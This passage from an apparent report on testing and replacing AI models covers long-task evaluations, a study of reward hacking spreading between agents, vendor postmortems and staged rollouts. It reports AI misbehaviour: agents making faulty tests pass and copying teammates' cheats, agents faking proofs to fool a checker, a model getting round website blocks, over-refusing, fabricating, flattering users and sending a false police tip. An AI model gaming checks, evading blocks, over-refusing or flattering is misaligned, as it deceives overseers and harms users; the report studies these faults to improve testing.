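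The cheapest way to find out is to replay recorded jobs. Testers stop an old job at various points, show the candidate everything that has happened so far, and ask it for the next step. OpenAI's simulations of past ChatGPT conversations work in much the same way, one reply at a time. The tasks are real, and testers can compare each answer with what the incumbent did. However, the candidate always continues from the incumbent's history, so its own mistakes never carry over into later steps. A replay therefore can't measure self-conditioning, and it reveals little about how well the candidate repairs its errors.

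To measure behaviour on long tasks, testers have to let the candidate do the whole job. Each run needs a fresh copy of the original files and databases, and a simulation of everything outside them, such as customers who reply to emails. Replies recorded from the incumbent's runs can't replace the simulation, because they stop being useful once the candidate does something different. Each job also needs several runs, since one success may be luck. Full-length runs are slow and expensive, and even ten without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Testers can learn more from each run by counting the model's mistakes and how many it repaired, as well as recording whether the job succeeded.

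Simulated businesses test whether a model can stay coherent over a very long period. In Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices. Anthropic first reported in its system card for Fable 5 that the model did best at maximum effort, but corrected this to high effort two days later. More reasoning is evidently not always better on long work, so a customer may be able to spend less without getting worse results. The score still needs interpretation, because a model could reach the same final balance by running the business well or by cheating its suppliers.

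Testers therefore have to read transcripts, and long jobs produce too many for people to read in full. Anthropic uses other models to summarise long transcripts in pieces and then summarise the summaries. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic had Sonnet 4 rate every summary of behaviour from the later stages of training for anything surprising or worrying. This review found familiar faults, such as overusing tools and overcomplicating solutions. A summary could easily omit a small but serious action, so this method is better at finding habits than isolated incidents.

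Anthropic similarly reviewed tens of thousands of Sonnet 5's training transcripts and found that the model increasingly made up information during training, especially when a task didn't provide enough to solve it. Haiku 4.5 also made up information when it filled in the police form. A short test that always provides the necessary information would give a model no reason to make any up.

Anthropic also let its own staff and some outside customers use early versions of Sonnet 5. Staff complained of too many refusals, too much hedging and excessive suspicion of prompt injection. Outside users said the model was too eager to look for workarounds when someone had deliberately withheld a tool. Automated monitoring of Sonnet 5's use inside the company found similar behaviour during evaluations, where the model occasionally tried to get round a block on certain websites and sometimes succeeded.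 The monitoring found no long-running deception, but Anthropic cautioned that it was less informative than usual because staff had used Sonnet 5 so little outside evaluations. Staff may well prefer the company's most capable model for their own work, in which case pilots will tend to produce the least evidence about the smaller models that customers use most.

### The length of safety tests

Safety tests are often much shorter than the work customers give a model. Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5 in automated conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons, romance scams and violent extremism. It failed at most 5% of the time in any category, whereas Haiku 3.5 had failed up to 25% of the time in some. A single question could not have shown that Haiku 4.5 noticed when someone who claimed to be a molecular biologist gradually drifted away from legitimate questions, while Haiku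 3.5 more often went on trusting the claim.

Results for Opus 5.5 also show that single-reply tests are a poor substitute for tests of longer conversations. Anthropic found it slightly worse than Opus 5 on single requests, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it was better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, which someone who saw only the single-reply results could have missed.

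Fifteen turns is still short for an agent. Haiku 4.5's context window holds 200,000 tokens, and 15 turns of 1,000 tokens each would fill less than a tenth of it. Anthropic also trained the model to track how much room it had left, so that it would persist when there was plenty and wrap up when there was little, and found that this helped stop it giving up early or cutting corners. Because this training makes the model's behaviour depend on how full the window is, a test that fills only a tenth of it can't show how the model behaves when it is nearly full. Short tests can also miss faults in the software that manages an agent's memory, such as the memory bug in Claude Code.

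Long conversations don't always make a model worse, and newer models degrade less in them. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's character drifted substantially less in long conversations than Sonnet 4.6's. A customer replacing an old model may therefore gain more on long jobs than short tests suggest.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many deployments now include several agents, but even a full-length run of one agent leaves out the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone still does so after seeing a teammate cheat. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model.

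Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to fit them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file showing their teammates' code, with a label for each submission. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

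When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among those that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Luna's cheating rate was 44% with no cheats in the file, compared with 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. A single-agent test can therefore catch part of the problem if it uses the exact instructions from the real system.

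Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the result can't be extended to Sonnet or Haiku. The ranking also may not hold across studies, since Vaid mentions another in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still copied it. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was marked "accepted".

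The habit could also carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again in the same conversation on a new problem that started with an empty file. The rate was 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. This resembles Sinha's finding that deleting earlier turns reduces self-conditioning, and it suggests that starting new sessions often is an easy precaution.

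Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads depends a lot on the task, and Vaid used only programming problems with a single faulty test.

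In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, but agents can also start cheating without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true and the automatic checker accepted it. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

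Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work, and that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. A customer considering a switch between models can easily adapt the first idea by leaving in the shared workspace a cheating solution marked as accepted, then counting how often the current model and the candidate each copy it.

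## Why were changes that had passed their tests reversed?

A developer can test a change for weeks, find nothing wrong, and still have to withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published postmortems explaining how changes that passed review made their products worse. These reports are useful because they describe the tests each company ran beforehand as well as the failure. Since the companies are describing their own decisions, it helps to compare their accounts with what users and journalists recorded at the time.

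### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is a program in which a Claude model reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the program that together led to weeks of complaints. The models' parameters stayed the same, and customers who used the models through Anthropic's API saw no difference.

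| Change | Purpose | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Lower cost and delay | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | Shorter output | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss and thought the time saved was worth it. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at medium. It restored the high default after more customers said they would rather start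 at high effort and lower it for simple tasks.

Whether a slight loss in quality is worth accepting depends on the work. Suppose medium effort saves a programmer who costs $60 an hour two minutes per task, or $2, but makes the task three percentage points more likely to fail. If a failure takes half an hour to fix, the extra failures cost an average of 90 cents per task and the change saves money, but if it takes two hours, they cost $3.60 and the change loses money. The loudest complaints came from people with difficult projects. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, who called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, proposed trying high effort as the default for business customers, which would have suited them and other users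 better than one setting for everyone.

The second change was meant to make returning to an old session cheaper. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic temporarily stores recently processed text in a cache so that the next request costs less. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the text, and the next request has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives Cherny's extreme example, a session of 900,000 tokens. Anthropic decided to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour.

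Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast, so the change probably increased costs, although it was intended to cut them.

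Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7 was wordier than the model before it. It added a line to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the word limits.

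A drop that size is easy to miss. If the prompt change flips 10% of answers, the standard error of the difference on 100 tasks is about 3.2 percentage points, more than the three-point drop itself. Running many evaluations also makes it easy to find such a drop by chance. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chance that at least one evaluation would give a false alarm for both models is only about 5%, so seeing the drop in both makes Anthropic's finding much more convincing. Anthropic gives neither the number of evaluations nor a margin of error, but it had little to lose by removing the line.

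### Why Anthropic couldn't reproduce the complaints

Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so people described different symptoms at different times.

Staff use didn't help much, because many employees ran a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the idle-session bug harder to find. One, on the company's own servers, changed how messages queued. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

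The bug had got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic called this a corner case, but some customers routinely returned to idle sessions. According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, Willison had 11 sessions open when the postmortem came out and worked mostly in stale ones. A full-length test of an agent would probably have missed the bug too, since automated tests don't normally sit idle for an hour and then resume.

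Users had also gathered evidence. Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun editing files straight away instead of reading them first. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the model's full reasoning. That might explain why users saw less reasoning, but not why Claude read less before editing. However, Nolan dates the shift to late February and early March, so some of it may have come before the first of the three changes.

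Another complaint in Nolan's article points to the second change, the idle-session bug. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive over roughly the first two weeks of April, even though he had set the effort to maximum. The lower default can't have caused his problems, but the bug could have caused some of them. The bug also makes it harder to judge Anthropic's decision to restore high effort on April 7. It was still active then, and it may have affected some of the customers who blamed medium effort. It can't account for all their complaints, because some began before the bug did.

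Many users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the effort setting to save scarce computing power, but the company denied this in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The tests would have had the same gaps whatever the motive.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, it had to decide whether the evidence justified replacing the existing version. A customer considering a cheaper model faces the same kind of decision, although OpenAI's update was not an attempt to save money. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's decision in unusual detail.

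The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

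Before release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and some high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other people's, the new version seemed popular.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

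None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. The expert testers hadn't mentioned sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it was a fair test of whether people liked the answers, but not of whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the trial used the same ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to flatter people for approval would do well in it.

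Some invented numbers show how much weight the testers' doubts deserved. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. After such a warning, the chance of a fault is

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

A successful user trial would normally lower the 25% chance that the update is faulty. But if users enjoy the fault, a faulty update is at least as likely to succeed in the trial as a good one, so the chance stays at 25% or rises.

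In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. That is fair, but giving the testers a veto would block many good updates, since three warnings in four are false alarms in the invented example. OpenAI could instead have asked the testers what felt wrong and written a test for it, which would have taken much less time than holding back every update that somebody disliked.

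OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### Anthropic's server faults of 2025

Anthropic traced an earlier run of complaints, in August and September 2025, to faults in the systems that run its models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three of these faults.

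The first fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there, so some users were affected more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4.

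The second fault, a configuration mistake, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third affected a fast, approximate method that Anthropic used to find the most likely next tokens, from which the model picks one. The method should have made mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but under certain conditions a bug in the compiler, the software that translates the program for the chip, made it drop the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

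The third fault affected Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a model that corrects its mistakes gets full marks on a test that scores only the finished task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a different criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program) and thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations of the model. His criticism is persuasive for the compiler bug, because a check that the most likely token is still on the list is far more sensitive than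 a coding benchmark. But the check would have to cover the right conditions, since the bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details such as which operations ran before it.

### Causes and remedies

The failures had four main causes, and the companies promised something for each.

| Cause | Example | Main remedy promised |
|---|---|---|
| A known loss, valued wrongly | Medium effort in Claude Code | Gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might reduce intelligence |
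| A condition no test covered | Idle sessions | More staff on the public version, better automated code review |
| The same | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Continuous evaluations on the live systems |
| Too narrow a set of tests | Word limits | Broad evaluations of each model for every change to the system prompt |
| A trait nobody measured | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A sycophancy test, and power to block a release over behaviour |

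The remedy for the word limits fits its cause best, because a broader set of evaluations revealed the problem. Anthropic has explained that its evaluations for Claude Code first covered narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and only later more complex behaviour. A word limit would look like an improvement on a test of concision.

Anthropic's tests had already shown the loss, so more evaluations wouldn't have prevented the mistake over reasoning effort. The company needed to know how much customers minded, and a gradual release helps only if it's used to find out. Letting people choose the level of effort addresses the problem more directly, provided they know about the choice and can make it. In April, according to Nolan, some paying users of Anthropic's other products couldn't change the default.

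Having more staff use the public version would have helped only a little in catching the idle-session bug, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions of that version too. Automated code review looks more promising. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the code it depended on, and the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 didn't. But this was one bug the company already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raises on code without bugs.

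A test for sycophancy doesn't help detect other traits that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI also made more general promises, saying it would block releases based on human judgement of the model's behaviour, even when the numbers looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try an update first. Volunteers who give detailed comments could describe an unexpected problem that a thumbs-up can't express, though they may not be typical users.

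### Whether the remedies worked

After the server faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests of its live systems. When users complained again in spring 2026, it could immediately confirm that the systems running the models were unaffected, whereas finding faults there in 2025 had taken weeks. This is some evidence that the monitoring had improved, though Anthropic doesn't say how it ruled those systems out. The improvement didn't extend to Claude Code itself, where its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems users described.

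There is little evidence about whether Anthropic kept the promises it made in April 2026. It wanted staff to have the same experience as customers, but two months later they had hardly used Sonnet 5 outside evaluations. Huxiu's *Anthropic 发布 Claude Opus 5，性能接近 Fable 5 但价格减半* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic found it could delete more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. Willison also mentions the cut. Anthropic had promised broad evaluations for this kind of change. But it had also found no regression from the word limits at first, so the July result is reassuring only to the extent that the evaluations behind it were broad.

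One Reddit user reported that the word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ treats this report as confirmed and adds that the user got better results from a script that countered the instructions. The better results are weak evidence that the limits remained, because a script that makes the model check its work could help either way.

OpenAI published its promises four days after it began the rollback, too early to know whether they would work. Its later simulations of ChatGPT conversations measure unwanted behaviour before a release, a measurement it lacked in April 2025. They only partly solve the problem, since they greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would pass off calculations as web searches.

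### Quick reversal as a substitute for testing

There is a case for testing less and reversing faulty changes faster. Real use exposed faults that weeks of testing had missed, and OpenAI expects its evaluations to miss some subtle problems. Testing also delays improvements. If a fault is mild and a developer can remove it within days, as Anthropic did with the word limits, a few days of slightly worse code may be acceptable.

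The harm depends on how long the fault lasts:

total harm = requests per day × share of requests harmed × days until reversal × average harm

A fault that spoils one in 1,000 of 10 million daily requests spoils 40,000 in four days and 340,000 in 34. Restoring the old version is usually the quick part of a reversal, and took OpenAI about a day. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its change to the effort setting, even though users complained almost at once, because it first tried to make the setting clearer. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not only a detailed explanation weeks later. Customers who know that something has changed can return to the old setting themselves. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the server faults, acknowledged the routing fault only after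 the company had corrected it.

Reversing a change quickly also depends on someone noticing the fault. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to its users, but much of the work that customers give to cheap models is done without anyone reading the output. InfoQ describes complaints that Claude Code hands some tasks to the smaller Haiku more often than users expect, which they can see only in detailed logs. One user pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but may not show in an automated pipeline until three tasks later. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip that Haiku 4.5 had sent, and by then there was nothing to roll back.

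Restoring the old version also does not undo what the new one did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so at least 70 million people used it on an average day. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to do something harmful, that would be 700 people a day. Likewise, rolling back an agent does not restore files it deleted or reverse a payment it made to the wrong supplier. Testing before release is most valuable for faults that cause permanent harm and for faults that customers are unlikely to notice.

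A customer that switches to a cheaper model may also find it harder to reverse the change than Anthropic and OpenAI did. Both companies still had the old version and could restore it whenever they chose. A customer can go back only if the developer still offers the old model and the customer's prompts and software still work with it.

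## How is a replacement checked on real traffic before it takes over?

A customer who may not be able to undo a switch has good reason to make it gradually. Customers usually start by running the candidate on copies of live requests, without showing users its answers, and comparing those answers with the incumbent's. They then move a small share of users to the candidate. If nothing goes wrong, they increase the share, keeping the incumbent ready in case they have to switch back.

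### Copies of live requests

In a shadow deployment, the customer's software sends each live request to both the current model and the new one. Users see only the current model's answer, and the software stores the new model's answer. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deployment, because engineers can observe the new model under real conditions without affecting the working system.

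Shadowing shows how the candidate handles requests that nobody thought to put in a test, such as a blank email or a contract pasted in twice. It also measures the candidate's real speed and token use. Shadowing with a cheap candidate adds little to the bill, about 5% for running Haiku 5.5 alongside Sonnet 5.5 at the list prices used earlier. Grading is manageable if the answers are simple labels, because people only need to read the cases where the two models disagree.

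Like replaying a recorded job, copying a request to the candidate can't show what would have happened after the candidate's response. Suppose a user writes "cancel my order" and the incumbent asks which one, but the candidate would have cancelled the latest. The user's reply answers the incumbent's question, so it can't be used to judge how the candidate would have done.

The problem is worse for agents because the customer has to block the candidate from sending, buying or deleting anything. The test therefore can't show how a website would have responded or what the candidate would have done next. Shadowing is still a good way to catch the first harmful action. It would have recorded Haiku 4.5 trying to submit its false murder tip, and a reviewer could have seen the attempt before the tip reached the police.

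*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadowing for high-risk medical uses and says it should reveal the effect on workflow as well as accuracy. The claim about workflow seems too strong, because doctors don't see the candidate's answers during shadowing. Shadowing therefore can't show whether they would rely on those answers too much or lose time checking them.

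### Comparing by type of request

An average over all traffic can hide a serious loss. If the candidate scores one point higher than the current model on 90% of requests and nine points lower on the other 10%, the two models have the same average, but the candidate is a bad replacement if the 10% are refund claims.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found this kind of unevenness in a small manual trial of several Claude models. Code for database queries and logins stayed stable from one model to the next, while structured data in JSON format changed more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its outputs in extra metadata. A person would hardly notice, but a program that expects the old format may crash. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that the service may have silently changed, though ordinary variation between runs could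 also explain it.

On a large service, people can't grade enough answers by hand, and automatic graders make mistakes. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month. They compared candidate models on correctness, refusals and style, and used a Bayesian method to calibrate the automatic scores against a limited number of human judgements.

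A simplified example with invented numbers shows why calibration matters.

| | Candidate | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader approves | 95% | 93% |
| Approved answers that people find wrong | 2% | 1% |
| Rejected answers that people find acceptable | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected share of good answers | 95.1% | 96.3% |

The candidate's corrected figure is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951. The grader scored the candidate two points higher than the incumbent, but the incumbent was better by about one point. The grader had marked the incumbent down too much for its style.

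A candidate that fails some types of request may only need different prompts, since the existing ones were written for the incumbent. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio tests a new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats until every test passes. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. But a pass is weaker evidence when the prompts were rewritten to achieve it. Tursio therefore finishes with a separate check on its current workload, and fresh shadow traffic can serve the same purpose.

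### Moving a small share of users

In a staged rollout, or canary deployment, some users receive the candidate's answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching delays, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and returning to the old model at once if these measures get worse. The customer should randomly assign each user to one model. Otherwise a conversation may switch between models, and nobody can tell which one caused a complaint.

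This stage shows how users and other software respond to the candidate, and it limits the damage from common faults. Suppose a service gets 10,000 requests a day and moves 5% of them to the candidate for two days. A fault that spoils 2% of answers would occur about 20 times in those 1,000 requests, instead of 400 times if everyone had switched. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in the trial. At a service with 10 million requests a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times in such a trial, but someone would have to be looking for it to find it.

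Two days is also too short to catch some problems. It may not include the end of the month, when the invoices arrive, and some failures, like the false police tip, take weeks to come to light. Keeping the replacement on a small share of traffic for longer reduces the customer's savings but allows time for late complaints to arrive.

User ratings can make a harmful change look like a success, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. They may also favour models that think too little, because users notice a long wait immediately but notice a wrong answer only if they check it. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because users preferred faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same update accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, meant for users who wanted more thinking, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it.

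Measures that don't depend on users' opinions can catch some of what ratings miss. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its small reasoning model o4-mini after less than a week. The update was meant to improve answer length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected more content flags. A business using a model could similarly track refunds, corrections by staff or code that programmers later undo.

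The first group of users should also resemble the rest. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began rolling out GPT-6 Sol to paying customers on October 7, 2026, and planned to start rolling out the smaller GPT-6 Luna to free users a day later. The first day could reveal faults in the shared software, but very little about how Luna would behave.

To be able to switch back to the incumbent, the customer also has to save the old prompts and settings and make sure the incumbent can still read any records the candidate has written. A blue-green deployment makes switching back possible by maintaining two complete copies of the system, one in use and the other on standby.

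### Letting the small model pass on difficult cases

A customer can also replace the current model for only part of the work. In a cascade, unlike in ordinary routing, the small model answers first, and the software passes the request to the large model if the small model's confidence is too low. Confidence here is the probability the small model assigned to its own answer, so the customer needs a service that returns that probability.

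The difficulty is deciding how much confidence to demand. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, present a method called BARGAIN for classification tasks, in which every answer is one of a fixed set of labels. hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, which covers a talk by Shankar, gives a simple version:

1. Run the small model on the records and note its confidence in each label.
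2. Label a sample of about 500 records with the large model.
3. For each possible confidence threshold, calculate how often the two models agree on the records above it.
4. Choose the cheapest threshold that meets the accuracy target. This is normally the lowest one, because it leaves the most records to the small model.

Here is an invented sample of 500, with a target of 90%.

| Confidence threshold | Records above it | Agreement | 90% lower bound |
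|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| 0.90 | 325 | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| 0.70 | 450 | 88.9% | 87.0% |

A threshold of 0.80 seems to meet the target, but this may be due to chance in the sample, and the lower bound is under 90%. The cautious choice is 0.90, which leaves 65% of the records to the small model. If the large model costs 20 times as much as the small one, the bill falls by about 60%.

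Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. To limit this risk, BARGAIN starts at the highest confidence threshold and stops at the first one that fails. It can end up with a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold it tests passes by mistake. The test limits the chance of that to a value δ that the customer chooses, however many thresholds there are. BARGAIN also samples records as it goes, taking more where it needs them. Its test is valid for small samples, unlike the approximation used for the bounds in the table.

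The default settings guarantee, with at least 90% probability, that at least 90% of the final labels match the large model's. The guarantee applies to the collection the customer sampled, so next month's records need a new sample.

How often the cascade agrees with the large model is different from how often it is right. If the large model is right on 95% of records and the cascade agrees with it on 90%, the cascade's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. Only correct labels from people or another reliable source can narrow that range.

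A small model can also agree with the large one most of the time and still be useless. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a small model that never reports fraud could agree with the large one 99% of the time. One version of BARGAIN instead guarantees finding a chosen share of the rare cases. But Zeighami and colleagues proved that when such cases are very scarce, methods of this kind can't guarantee finding them in every possible dataset without raising many false alarms.

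In the BARGAIN experiments on text, GPT-4o mini stood in for GPT-4o on four yes-or-no questions, each with 1,000 documents or slightly fewer. The table shows the share of GPT-4o calls that BARGAIN avoided.

| Question | One threshold | A threshold for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Does a review compare the game with another? | 41.8% | 36.7% |
| Does a court reverse an earlier ruling? | 48.0% | 58.6% |
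| Does a film character act on false information? | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Did a Wikipedia discussion lead to a reversed edit? | 48.1% | 42.9% |

When the small model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it agrees with the large one, as with the film scripts, the guarantee still holds but the saving almost disappears. The saving also depends on the size of the job, since labelling 500 records takes half of a set of 1,000 but only 0.5% of a set of 100,000. According to hamel.dev, a follow-up method called Task Cascades cut costs by a further 48.5% on average, partly by giving the cheap model simpler questions and only the most relevant parts of each document.

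### Replacing a model for one recurring task

In *Poodle*, a VLDB workshop paper, Strassenburg, Glavic and Rabl (2026) propose automating the whole switch. Their "just-in-time model replacement" would monitor a customer's requests to a large model and detect when the same task keeps recurring. It would then distil the large model into a small specialised one, compare the two, and offer the customer the cheaper one. After the switch, it would keep sending some requests to both models to check that the small one was still good enough.

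The prototype classified film reviews as positive or negative, using a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. Strassenburg and colleagues assumed that the system would switch to the small model after 5,000 requests and that developing that model would cost $4. On those assumptions, the system would pay for itself after about 8,000 requests if it replaced GPT-5.5, and after about 40,000 if it replaced the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing GPT-5.5 would save about $2,230 per million requests.

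They call the small model's accuracy competitive. It got 90% of the reviews right after training on 5,000 of the large model's labels, while the large model got 93.7%. If GPT-5.5 had the same lead, the small model would make 37,000 more mistakes per million requests, and switching would save money only if each extra mistake cost less than about six cents. A mistake may well cost less than that on a film review, but probably not on a complaint about a dangerous product. Searching for a better starting model raised the accuracy to about 92%, which would let the switch break even at twice the cost per mistake.

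Strassenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter trial saves more money but is more likely to miss a bad model. The prototype doesn't yet have the continuous monitoring that would catch one after the trial. But a model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" avoids many of the safety problems of a cheaper agent, because it can't delete a file or message the police.

### GPT-5's router

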